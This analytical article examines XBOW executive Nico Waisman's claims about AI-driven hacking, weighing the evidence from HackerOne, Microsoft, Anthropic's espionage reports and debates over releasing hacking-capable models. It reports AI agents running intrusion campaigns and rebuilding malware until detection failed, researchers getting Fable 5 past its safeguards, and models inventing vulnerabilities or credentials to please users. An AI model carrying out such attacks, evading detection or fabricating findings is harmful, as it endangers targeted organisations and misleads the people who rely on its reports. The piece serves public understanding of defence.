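# Nico Waisman on how autonomous AI hacking shifts the offense–defense balance

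## Who is Nico Waisman, and what can an AI penetration tester do?

Nico Waisman is a security researcher who started out in Argentina's early hacking scene. He is now the chief information security officer of XBOW, a company that sells an AI system that attacks its customers' software to find flaws. In blog posts and interviews since 2025, he has argued that AI makes hacking cheap and easy to scale, and that criminals will benefit from this before most defenders do, a period XBOW calls the "chaos phase." He has also argued that defenders should use the same kind of tool on their own systems. His argument concerns the offense–defense balance, which is how hard and costly it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Cheap hacking could tilt that balance toward criminals, or toward defenders if software owners attack their own software first and repair what they find.

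An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break into or misuse a system. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. The journalist Brian Krebs, replying to a reader's comment on his article in Krebs on Security (2026), reserves the term for unpatched flaws that attackers already use, but Waisman uses it in the wider sense. A penetration test is an authorized attack on a system to find flaws that a real attacker could use. Human specialists traditionally spend a few weeks on one and then deliver a report. A bug bounty program invites outsiders to do similar work and pays them for each flaw they report. HackerOne, the platform on which XBOW became known, hosts such programs for many companies, along with disclosure programs that accept reports but usually pay nothing.

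### From exploits to defense and back

Waisman had no formal training and no career plan, according to SecurityWeek. Early in his career, he worked on reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and vulnerability development at Immunity, a firm known for its attack tools, according to The Org's *Nico Waisman*. SC Media's *Nico Waisman* credits him with helping to drive the sale of Immunity to Cyxtera Technologies in 2018. He then held security posts at Semmle, which made tools for searching source code for flaws, and at GitHub, where he led the Security Lab, a group that brings security researchers and open-source developers together.

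Waisman spent some 20 years on the attacking side before first moving to defense at the ride-sharing company Lyft, according to Security Conversations' *Nico Waisman, Head of Privacy & Security, Lyft* (2021). As Lyft's chief information security officer, he had to protect a large company and its customers' data. He returned to offense when Oege de Moor, the creator of the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot, left GitHub and asked him to help build an AI hacker.

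So he knows both trades first-hand, which gives some weight to his views on how attackers and defenders work. He also has a commercial interest in those views, because XBOW earns money when organizations conclude that they need more AI-driven attacks on their own software, which is what he advises. XBOW sponsored the March 2026 interview that contains his fullest description of the product. SiliconANGLE (2026) disclosed the sponsorship and said that sponsors have no editorial control.

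### Agents and validators

In that interview, with theCUBE, Waisman described XBOW as a tool for managing a penetration test. The customer names a web application and specifies how XBOW may attack it. A coordinator then sends out what he called a swarm of agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly sends a request to the site, reads the response and picks the next step. Each agent works on part of the application, while the coordinator stops the agents from interfering with one another or doing damage, such as deleting database tables. After a couple of hours, the customer has the findings and a log of the network traffic and every step the models took.

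XBOW had not trained a model of its own when Waisman gave the interview. It benchmarks other developers' models and switches between them, using one for discovery, perhaps another for a certain type of attack and another for safety. XBOW therefore improves whenever those models do, but a good part of its skill comes from models that others can use too.

Waisman put the most stress on the validator, a separate check of whether a flaw reported by an AI agent is real. If the check fails, the agent goes back to work. Language models need this check because they tend to supply whatever the user asked for; Waisman said they are always trying to please. A model instructed to find a flaw will often produce a convincing report of one that does not exist. Someone then has to investigate the report, so a tool that raises dozens of false alarms can easily waste more time than it saves.

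Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor at New York University who works on XBOW's AI, is stricter about verification. In a talk summarized in NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, he told his audience not to trust a language model's claim that a vulnerability exists, but to verify it with ordinary, deterministic software. Cross-site scripting, for example, is a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. To confirm it, XBOW's validator opens the affected page in an automated browser and checks whether the code runs, so the result does not depend on how the agent words its report.

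Waisman wrote in *The Road to Top 1*, his June 24, 2025 post for XBOW, that some of the company's validators use a language model themselves. By Dolan-Gavitt's reasoning, those must be the weaker ones. De Moor told CyberScoop for its 2025 article *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that false positives ran from zero to 10%, depending on the type of flaw, which is consistent with that reasoning.

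When the check is strict, wrong guesses waste little more than computing time. In a podcast that XBOW's *Finding Large Bounties with Large Language Models* summarizes, Waisman argues that hallucinations can even be an advantage. A model that hallucinates will try unusual routes into a system, some of which work, and the validator discards the rest.

### The HackerOne trial of 2025

XBOW's staff first tested the system on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden piece of data. They then tested it on 104 more realistic scenarios of their own design, and later on open-source web applications, where it had access to the source code and found zero-days. Waisman explained in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that each stage left room for doubt, because the scenarios were artificial and open-source applications tend to be smaller and simpler than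 the systems large companies run. On HackerOne, XBOW could test live targets without seeing their code, and the targets' owners would judge each report themselves.

The trial's results are old for this field and are best read as a record of what was possible at the time. De Moor told CyberScoop that only a year before the trial, the best models solved about 16% of capture-the-flag challenges, and only simple ones. The models on sale now are far ahead of those from early 2025.

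XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports by the time of Waisman's June post, which gives their status as follows.

| Status | Reports | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | The owner fixed the flaw |
| Triaged | 303 | The owner acknowledged the flaw, mostly without going on to fix it |
| New | 33 | The report was waiting for a first look |
| Pending | 125 | The owner had yet to finish reviewing it |
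| Duplicate | 208 | The owner already had a report of the same flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The owner saw nothing that called for action |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report did not qualify; XBOW's staff closed most of these themselves |

If "accepted" means resolved or triaged, owners had accepted 433 reports, about 41% of everything XBOW sent. Excluding undecided reports raises the share to 49%. Another 23% of the decided reports were duplicates, which are usually real flaws that somebody else found first, and the remaining 28% were informative or not applicable. Waisman attributed many of the informative verdicts to program rules, such as those excluding flaws in third-party software. That is plausible, since a flaw can be real but outside a program's scope. But his figures contradict the statement in the same post that program owners confirmed every submission as a real and actionable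 issue.

For the preceding 90 days, Waisman listed 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low-severity reports. These 885 reports are roughly twice the number that owners had accepted, so the total must include unconfirmed ones.

XBOW made headlines with two rankings. In June 2025 it stood first on HackerOne's leaderboard for the United States, and in August Waisman announced that it had also come first worldwide for the second quarter. HackerOne awards reputation points for the quantity and complexity of the bugs a participant reports, so a hacker can climb with a few grave flaws or many lesser ones, and neither ranking measures general skill. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told CyberScoop that XBOW had climbed the second way. Its impact score was around 17 on a scale from 1 to 50, a sign of mostly low- and medium-severity findings. De Moor said that XBOW's bounties had so far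 brought in less than the system cost to run. HackerOne later separated companies from individuals on its leaderboards, after complaints that a venture-funded firm was competing against individuals.

Waisman's most disputed phrase in the June post was that XBOW "requires no human input." That holds for the testing itself, but by his own account in the same post, people helped select the targets beforehand and reviewed the findings afterward. XBOW's staff used language models and some manual curation to work out which targets each program allowed, and they built a scoring system to pick the most promising of several hundred thousand possible targets. The security team reviewed every finding before submission because HackerOne requires this of automated tools. De Moor told CyberScoop that people choose the target and may supply login details, and the system then works alone until it reports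 its exploits. If a task took more than 100 attempts, engineers treated that as a sign that the system needed adjusting. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, called XBOW "autonomous within the scope you set for it," which seems about right.

In a long Hacker News discussion, copied on the site frontpage, several commenters doubted that a system should be called autonomous when humans filter both its inputs and its outputs. One asked how the system's earnings compared with those of top human hackers. Another pointed out that Walt Disney had judged 22 of 24 closed reports valid, but AT&T only 3 of 43.

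Dolan-Gavitt answered some of this in the thread. He conceded that many of the findings were cross-site scripting, but said this was because the flaw is so common, and that other findings were critical. He said that every report came with executable proof, and that many rejections reflected the policies of individual programs or the bad luck of reporting a flaw just after someone else had.

Waisman's post does not say how many findings XBOW's staff rejected to arrive at the thousand they submitted. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers were mostly approving sound reports or filtering out many bad ones. De Moor's range of zero to 10% for false positives comes closest to an answer. In the podcast behind XBOW's *A Conversation with Nico Waisman*, Waisman later responded to the critics by saying that the experiment sped up the product's development and anticipated the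 wider adoption of such tools. By August 2025 the company had stopped pursuing the leaderboard to concentrate on testing customers' software before release, and Waisman was presenting XBOW as an aid to human testers rather than a replacement for them.

### The Microsoft findings of 2026

One complaint about the 2025 trial was that XBOW had collected easy bugs. Amélie Koran, a security practitioner who had looked at its HackerOne profile, told CyberScoop they were "surface material." That complaint is much harder to sustain after March 2026, when Microsoft credited XBOW with finding a critical flaw in an online service called the Devices Pricing Program. The flaw allowed remote code execution, meaning an outsider could run commands on Microsoft's machines, and it rated 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Krebs on Security covered it independently and reported that Microsoft had already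 fixed the problem on its own side, so Windows users had nothing to do. Ben McCarthy, an engineer at the security company Immersive, told Krebs the case showed that AI agents could find flaws this serious without access to source code.

Waisman (2026), in *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW*, added two more critical flaws, both in the search engine Bing. He called the three the first critical vulnerabilities that an autonomous AI had found in Microsoft's cloud, and the kind of result that takes experienced researchers weeks. McCarthy had more cautiously called the first flaw one of the earliest AI discoveries to receive an official catalogue number for Windows. In a follow-up later that year, XBOW's *A Shell Is Worth a Thousand Images*, Waisman reported that Microsoft's advisories rate all three flaws at 9.8 and name XBOW as the finder,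 and that the credits had lifted XBOW into the top 10 of Microsoft's bounty ranking, where it was the only AI. The follow-up also includes the claim that no human was in the loop, for which XBOW is the only source. Microsoft's credit confirms that the flaws were real and who reported them, but not how much help the system had.

According to the follow-up, a validator nearly logged one of the real break-ins as a failure because XBOW had built it to recognize only one form of proof, and some of Microsoft's machines produced another. XBOW has given a rate for false alarms, but the near miss raises the question of how many real flaws its validators discard, which a customer who receives a clean report would want to know.

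In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Defense at AI speed* that its own multi-agent system had helped its researchers find 16 new flaws in the networking and authentication parts of Windows, four of them critical. The evidence that AI agents can find serious flaws in major software therefore no longer comes only from XBOW's account of its own product.

It is less clear how well AI can find flaws in business logic, where every component works as designed but an attacker still obtains something he should not. In 2025 Prins said that AI had trouble with these flaws, which can't be found without understanding what the application is for. Ellis similarly said that AI tools did best on flaws that are easy to test for and that a program can confirm. Waisman now says that newer reasoning models are getting better at business logic, and they may well be, but his Microsoft cases do not test this. All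 three were remote code execution, where a command either runs or does not, and XBOW itself says that none belonged to a new class of bug.

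## Why does he expect attackers to benefit first?

If AI agents can find critical flaws in Microsoft's services, criminals can use them too. That alone does not mean criminals will gain more than defenders, or sooner. XBOW argued that they will in its 2025 essay *The Chaos Phase*, which the company's *Cybersecurity Trends* page credits to its founder, Oege de Moor. Waisman adopted the essay's central term but has repeated only part of its argument.

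### From scarce skill to cheap computing

De Moor first argues that skilled hackers have always been rare, among criminals as well as defenders, so a sophisticated attack only made sense if it promised a high return. He says AI removes that barrier because attackers now need computing power instead of expertise, and the price of running AI models keeps falling. Anyone can also download capable models and run them privately, where developers can't monitor their use. Groups that could run only a few careful operations can then run many, and criminals who lacked the skill can carry out attacks too.

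Large companies, meanwhile, adapt slowly. De Moor writes that compliance rules, budget cycles and old assumptions delay each new security measure, and that the threat has changed by the time the measure is in place. He cites a report by the security company Darktrace in which 45% of chief information security officers said they were not ready for AI-powered threats. He therefore forecasts 24 months in which successful break-ins and the damage they do will rise to unprecedented levels. After that, he expects defenders to get ahead, provided they also automate.

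The argument depends mostly on defenders being slow. They can buy the same models at the same falling price, so cheap skill by itself favors neither side. Attackers gain an advantage only if they adopt AI sooner, and de Moor supports that mostly with survey answers and a general description of how companies work. His "early signs of chaos" are also weak evidence. They include a 4,151% rise in phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and record numbers of stolen patient records. More phishing does not show that AI agents are breaking into software, and one breach at a large health company can produce a record year.

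Waisman gave his own version in the March 2026 interview with theCUBE. When he started, operating systems had few protections, and a hacker could go from finding a flaw to a working exploit in a couple of days. Better protections later made flaws slower to find and exploit, but the number of published flaws kept growing, and he expects AI-written code to add many more. He said AI now lets attackers work at scale, and the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it is falling again. He expected a chaos phase in which criminals in particular become faster and more accurate, and concluded that "we are not ready," while acknowledging that this is XBOW's business.

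He was also worried about autonomous assistants such as OpenClaw, which people with little technical knowledge install and then give unusually wide access to their systems. He said criminals were more excited about these assistants than he was. But he also saw a benefit in cheaper computing, which would let XBOW serve smaller companies and let its customers test more often. He did not say when the chaos phase would end or predict that defenders would get ahead; de Moor made both of those forecasts.

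### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used its Claude models for espionage. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A day later Waisman (2025), in *Autonomous Offense IRL*, called the campaign an early stage of the chaos phase. He wrote that AI had done roughly 80–90% of the group's tactical work, against about 30 organizations in technology, finance, government and chemical manufacturing. He expected what had been sophisticated state attacks to become standard through automation.

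Both figures match Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), but Waisman left out important qualifications. The 30 organizations were targets, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attack, when to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In its shorter summary, Anthropic estimated perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. XBOW built its validators to solve this problem, and Anthropic considers it an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

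Waisman incorrectly wrote that the agent made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic had made the same mistake in its summary, and on the day his post appeared it corrected the figure to thousands of requests, often several per second. Waisman also listed making phishing kits among the AI's tasks, but Anthropic does not report this.

The campaign does support the argument about scarce skill in one respect. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools and focused its own engineering on connecting them to Claude. Anthropic concluded that less experienced and less well-funded groups might be able to run similar attacks.

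Waisman doubted that a real Chinese state group would rely on a standard Anthropic model, because it would know that Anthropic watches for this activity and learns from it. He also thought it naïve to assume that sophisticated states had not already built private systems that leave no audit trail. The law firm Mishcon de Reya has similarly warned that skilled attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

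Later evidence weakens the first of these doubts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage operation that the company links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. The operators used AI at every stage and targeted more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the software no longer did. If the attribution is right, at least one serious state group accepted the risk of being watched. Waisman's suspicion about private systems is harder to check, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models.

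The same report contains the best evidence so far that attackers need less skill than they used to. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, copied more than 2,100 sets of cloud access tokens from over 40 corporate customers' accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, which CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) also covers, two Chinese undergraduates' automated research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

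Anthropic judges that even a year earlier, campaigns like those of the criminals and spies would have required many skilled operators. This is an expert estimate made without a controlled comparison. The cases show that some attackers have already made the change de Moor described, but not how common such campaigns are, because Anthropic chose notable ones.

### Is the exploitation window shrinking?

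The exploitation window is the time from the discovery of a flaw to its use in an attack. Nobody can measure it across all attacks, since attackers rarely reveal when they found a flaw. Published statistics instead measure from the disclosure of the flaw or the release of a patch, which can give a different result. If an attacker keeps a zero-day for a year before using it, the exploitation window is at least a year, but the statistics show an attack that came before disclosure.

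Evidence on Waisman's own measure therefore comes from individual cases. In one example from the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, write an exploit and get in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In October 2026, de Moor announced on XBOW's blog that the company's system had found and built a full chain of exploits for the Chrome browser in six days. These cases show that the window can be short, but not how the average has changed.

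According to *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's incident-response firm Mandiant, the mean time to exploit fell to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before a patch existed. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

So 64 days of the 70-day drop had already happened by 2024, before the first reported campaign run largely by AI. A negative average also means that zero-days weigh heavily in the sample. The average can fall further just because attackers use more zero-days, even if nobody turns a flaw into an attack any faster.

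The security company Rapid7 (2026) offers a measure closer to what most defenders face. It counts the days from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited. Rapid7 reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to five and the mean from 61 to 28.5. The number of newly disclosed serious flaws confirmed to have been exploited roughly doubled, from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. These figures support Waisman if the time to exploitation is measured from disclosure. But a flaw can be listed some time after it is first attacked, so the median and mean would also fall if officials updated the list faster. Rapid7 also attributes the change to other forms of automation and the trade in stolen access, so its figures don't isolate the effect of AI.

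VulnCheck (2026), which tracks exploits, found that attackers had used just 1% of the vulnerabilities in its 2025 data, although the amount of public exploit code had risen significantly. Cisco Talos (2026), the networking company's threat research group, reported that known exploited flaws grew only 13% in the first half of 2026, which was slow compared with the growth in published flaws. About 46% of the flaws under active attack dated from 2025 or earlier. Attackers who still succeed with flaws at least six months old have little need to exploit new ones faster.

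### A working exploit for a few dollars

Waisman cites *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, by Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), to support his claim that exploits have become fast and cheap to make. The researchers built a system of AI agents that starts from a published description of a flaw. The agents collect the public information about it, rebuild the vulnerable version of the software, write an exploit, and write a program that checks whether the exploit works. Other agents criticize the results along the way.

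The researchers tried it on 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025. It reproduced 428 of them, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. If that average includes the failures, each success still cost only about $5.40. The researchers cite an earlier project in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 flaws in Linux, or almost ten hours per flaw. The two projects covered different flaws, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

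No public demonstration of the attack was available for 231 of the agents' 428 successes. In a smaller test on 15 of the easier flaws, the agents still succeeded on nine with only the short official description to work from.

However, the study supports a narrower claim than Waisman's remark about exploit creation. All 841 flaws were in software with public source code and had a public patch, so the study measures what can happen after disclosure and doesn't cover discovery. The agents also attacked copies of the software that they had set up themselves, without the defenses of a real company. The system reproduced 73% of flaws in code libraries, 45% in web applications and 18% in desktop programs.

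On the other hand, the system ran on o3 and o4-mini, 2025 OpenAI models that current ones have far surpassed. Some failures came from the setup, which could not operate a graphical interface and stopped working on a flaw once the small budget for it ran out. The 51% is therefore better read as an early result that newer systems could exceed.

### Between a flaw and a break-in

An exploit that works on a test copy may be useless against a real organization. The security consultancy TrustedSec makes this objection in *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode*, named after a video-game cheat that lets players walk through walls. An attacker has to reach the vulnerable software, which may be on an internal network behind a login. The flaw must exist in a configuration that people use, and exploiting it must produce something more useful than a crash. Even then, other controls can stop the attack. For instance,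 a login that requires a physical security key will reject a stolen password, however persuasive the phishing message was.

AI does not remove these requirements, but it makes repeated attempts easy. An agent can try more variations than a human and keep going long after a human would have given up. Most companies also have inconsistent defenses, full of exceptions and half-finished projects, and an agent that keeps searching finds the gaps.

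TrustedSec gives the example of a flaw that met almost every condition. Adam Kues, a researcher at Searchlight Cyber, used four agents to find a way into WordPress, the widely used website software. He told them to work from a typical installation, because models otherwise tend to assume unlikely settings that make the task easier. The agents found a route that needed no login and worked on a standard installation, and WordPress responded by forcing automatic updates.

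TrustedSec expects most attempts to keep failing, but each failure to cost the attacker less. That fits GTG-1002, which tried to break into about 30 organizations and got into a handful. The objection should therefore lower expectations of how many flaws lead to break-ins, but it does not refute Waisman's concern about scale. He also separates flaws from break-ins when he sells XBOW, and told theCUBE that the best test of a flaw's impact is whether an attacker can exploit it in the customer's environment.

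In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University collected nine existing arguments for an advantage to attackers, nine for an advantage to defenders, and 48 propositions about the nature of cyber conflict, and considered how AI might change each. He found no single answer, since AI would strengthen some factors, weaken others and leave some unchanged. De Moor's argument depends on only a few such factors, chiefly the cost of skill and the speed of adoption, so he could be right about both and still be wrong about the overall balance.

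### The forecast after its first year

Heather Adkins of Google, the security entrepreneur Gadi Evron and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published a similar forecast in October 2025, in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. They also expected AI to turn rare expertise into a commodity, and warned that it could tip the balance further toward attackers, who already had the advantage. They were less confident about what would follow, and wrote that nobody knows how far attack and defense will each lend themselves to AI. They sketched a possible path for defenders, from AI-assisted research into flaws to networks that repair themselves. Their caution seems wiser than de Moor's assurance that defenders will get ahead if they adopt AI.

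De Moor's 24 months end by November 2027, since Waisman was already citing the essay in November 2025. More than half of the period has passed. XBOW lists a more recent webinar by the two men, *Exploited in 2026, Expected in 2027*, but none of the company's blog titles from mid-September to mid-November 2026 includes a new end date for the chaos phase.

The forecast looks half right so far. Criminals and state groups took up AI agents quickly, and the agents now carry out much of the work in some campaigns. There is less evidence of the unprecedented rise in successful break-ins that De Moor predicted. Cisco Talos reported modest growth of 13% for early 2026, although counts of exploited flaws miss attacks that begin with stolen credentials, as several of the ShinyHunters intrusions did. De Moor never said how large a rise would count as unprecedented, so we may not be able to tell whether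 he was right even with complete figures for 2027.

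## Who does he think should have access to AI hacking tools?

Waisman wants AI hacking tools to be open to almost any organization that identifies itself. He and XBOW's founder argued for this in *GPT-5.5* (Waisman and de Moor, 2026), a post published on April 23, 2026, the day OpenAI released the model of that name. They contrasted the release with Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic had announced two weeks earlier but withheld from the public.

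Only selected organizations could use Mythos, through a program called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Waisman and de Moor expected this to fail. They argued that an exclusive advantage never lasts long, because a restricted capability soon leaks or another developer rediscovers it. Until then, smaller organizations go without. Glasswing left out regional hospitals and mid-sized companies with a part-time security lead, although Waisman and de Moor thought such organizations needed the tools most. They preferred what they took to be OpenAI's policy of giving nearly everyone access, checking who they are, and keeping records so that abuse can be traced. They compared this to gun licensing,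 where owners register and are accountable for how they use their weapons.

The same post announced that XBOW was partnering with OpenAI and would offer its customers tests that run on GPT-5.5. XBOW benefits when other developers' models are easy to get, so the post's factual claims are worth checking.

### The vendor-sec precedent

The post's main historical example is vendor-sec, a private mailing list for Linux vendors that began in early 1997. Members told each other about undisclosed flaws and agreed on when to release the fixes. The list's managers vetted every applicant to prevent leaks, according to *vendor-sec*, a page on the wiki of Openwall, an open-source security project. Waisman and de Moor wrote that flaws leaked anyway, that insiders knew about dangers while everyone else stayed exposed, and that the debate over "full disclosure" settled the question. Supporters of full disclosure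 want researchers to publish flaws as early as possible, so that potential victims know as much as attackers.

The list did shut down after a break-in. Meissner (2011), who moderated it, told members in *Vendor-sec host compromised, shut down* that someone had broken into the server, probably on January 20 of that year, and had likely been reading their mail. He added that 80 to 100 people received the list's messages, so a leak by a member was always possible. After he posted this, the intruder came back and destroyed the installation.

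But his account doesn't fully support Waisman and de Moor's argument. He described an old server that its administrators no longer had time to keep secure, and he warned that members might leak information but didn't report any leaks. He doubted that a closed list was still worth having, partly because open-source projects had become better at handling their own flaws. Linux distributors still set up a new private list, and its organizer tried to make its contents less valuable to a thief. Full disclosure didn't win the wider debate outright either. Many researchers now tell the software's owner privately and give it time to prepare a patch before they publish. XBOW also reported its HackerOne findings privately to the owners first.

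The analogy also compares two different kinds of release. When someone publishes a flaw in a program, its maker can write a patch, and users can install it or switch the program off until there is one. When someone releases a hacking model, each defender has to run it on their own software, confirm the flaws it finds and fix them, while an attacker can use the same model against anyone who hasn't yet done so. The model also remains just as useful to the attacker after any one flaw is fixed.

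Outsiders can also benefit from a private program. A hospital without Mythos is safer if Microsoft uses it to fix Windows. Anthropic chose its partners with this in mind. When it added about 150 organizations in June 2026, it estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Still, fixing Windows doesn't fix flaws in the hospital's own booking system, so Waisman and de Moor are right that restricted access has a downside.

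### What OpenAI actually released

Waisman and de Moor described GPT-5.5 as "open to everyone in ChatGPT and Codex" (OpenAI's coding agent), but a few paragraphs later they wrote that every user is a registered company. These statements contradict each other, and neither matches OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI released the model to paying subscribers, including individuals on the Plus and Pro plans. Waisman and de Moor also expected access through the API, which lets other companies build on the model, to come later, and it came the next day.

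A bigger problem for their argument is that the public version refused much of the work they had in mind. At launch, OpenAI had warned that stricter filters on hacking requests might annoy some users, and said that verified defenders could apply for looser ones. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access and illustrated them with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The standard model would not write an exploit for it. The version for vetted defenders wrote one and tried it on a test server, but refused to run it against a live target. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted that request, building a program for attacking live targets and checking it by breaking into a local test copy.

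Penetration testing, which is XBOW's business, belonged to this top level. OpenAI offered that level as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. It trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests than the standard model, and did not intend it to be much more capable.

So the two companies' approaches were more alike than the post suggests, since both gave their least restricted version only to organizations they had vetted. OpenAI vetted more organizations and also sold a version with safeguards to the public, which is why Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* still called its approach more open.

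### Was GPT-5.5 as good as Mythos?

XBOW tested GPT-5.5 for a couple of weeks before its release. Ziegler (2026) explained in *GPT-5.5* that the company runs its agents against the vulnerable versions of open-source applications with known flaws, then counts how many of those flaws the agents miss. GPT-5 missed 40%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18%, and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 did better without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. With the code, GPT-5.5 scored so well that XBOW considered the benchmark finished.

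This is a sensible way to compare models inside XBOW's product. It is weaker evidence of their skill elsewhere, because Ziegler did not give the number of flaws or the rate of false alarms, and a model may have read about old flaws during training. He also did not publish a score for Mythos. He wrote only that GPT-5.5 seemed comparable "by all accounts," so his figures cannot support his colleagues' statement that the two models perform at a similar level.

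Better support came a week later from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. On its expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Opus 4.7, scored 48.6%. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten runs and Mythos in three, and that no model before Mythos had finished it. That one-run difference means very little. The network also had no active defenses, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted, so neither result shows that the models could break into a well-guarded company.

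Waisman and de Moor were therefore soon proved right about rediscovery. Anthropic had estimated that rivals would need six to 18 months to match Mythos, but OpenAI released a comparable model after 16 days. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, also pointed to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well when the user gave it more guidance. Their claim that restricted capabilities leak has less support, since Waisman and de Moor offered no case of a restricted AI model leaking.

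### The case for a head start

Anthropic restricted Mythos because it, too, expected others to catch up. In April it wrote that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely (quoted in Willison, 2026). In June it predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

Both sides therefore agree that exclusive access lasts only a short time. Anthropic wanted the makers of the most widely used software to find and fix its flaws first, while Waisman and de Moor thought the delay mainly hurt those without access.

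By June, according to Anthropic, its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Finding the flaws was easier than fixing them. In October, when it announced further help for defenders, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. This counts against the head start as Anthropic ran it, but it doesn't show that a wider release would have gone better, since attackers with the same model could have looked for the same unrepaired flaws.

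The two sides also had similar views on who would eventually need the tools. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced ones. It held off on a general release because, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards that were strong and precise enough.

### Identity checks and downloadable models

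Registration works when people use a model on its developer's servers, because the developer can see what they do there. That is how Anthropic was able to study GTG-1002. But developers can't monitor models that people download and run privately, as de Moor noted in *The Chaos Phase*. Khawam (2026) pointed out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Registration would therefore do little to control who uses these models.

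Waisman and de Moor wrote in the April post that the gap between proprietary and open models was shrinking fast. That helps their case against Anthropic but weakens their own proposal, because criminals who avoid registration give up less as the gap narrows. Waisman believes some states have private systems, and those states would not register either. Identity checks can therefore only delay attackers, as Anthropic's restrictions do, though they shut out fewer defenders.

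Checking who uses a tool also does not control what an agent does once it is running. In July 2026, Waisman said in XBOW's *The OpenAI and Hugging Face Incident* that the limits on a hacking agent must be outside the model.

### Government restrictions and the current rules

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from both, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not reliably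 check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. The order gave no details. Anthropic replied that weaker models found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which is from a Chinese series of downloadable models, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, attackers could still get the same help from other models, and Waisman's argument about rediscovery fits this case better than it fits Mythos.

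The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. If Anthropic had already verified its users' nationality, it could have kept the models running for Americans. Waisman and de Moor had not made this argument for identity checks.

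OpenAI soon came under pressure too. It first gave GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted users, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), while objecting that this should not become the long-term default. Two months earlier, Waisman and de Moor had praised OpenAI for rejecting such a private club.

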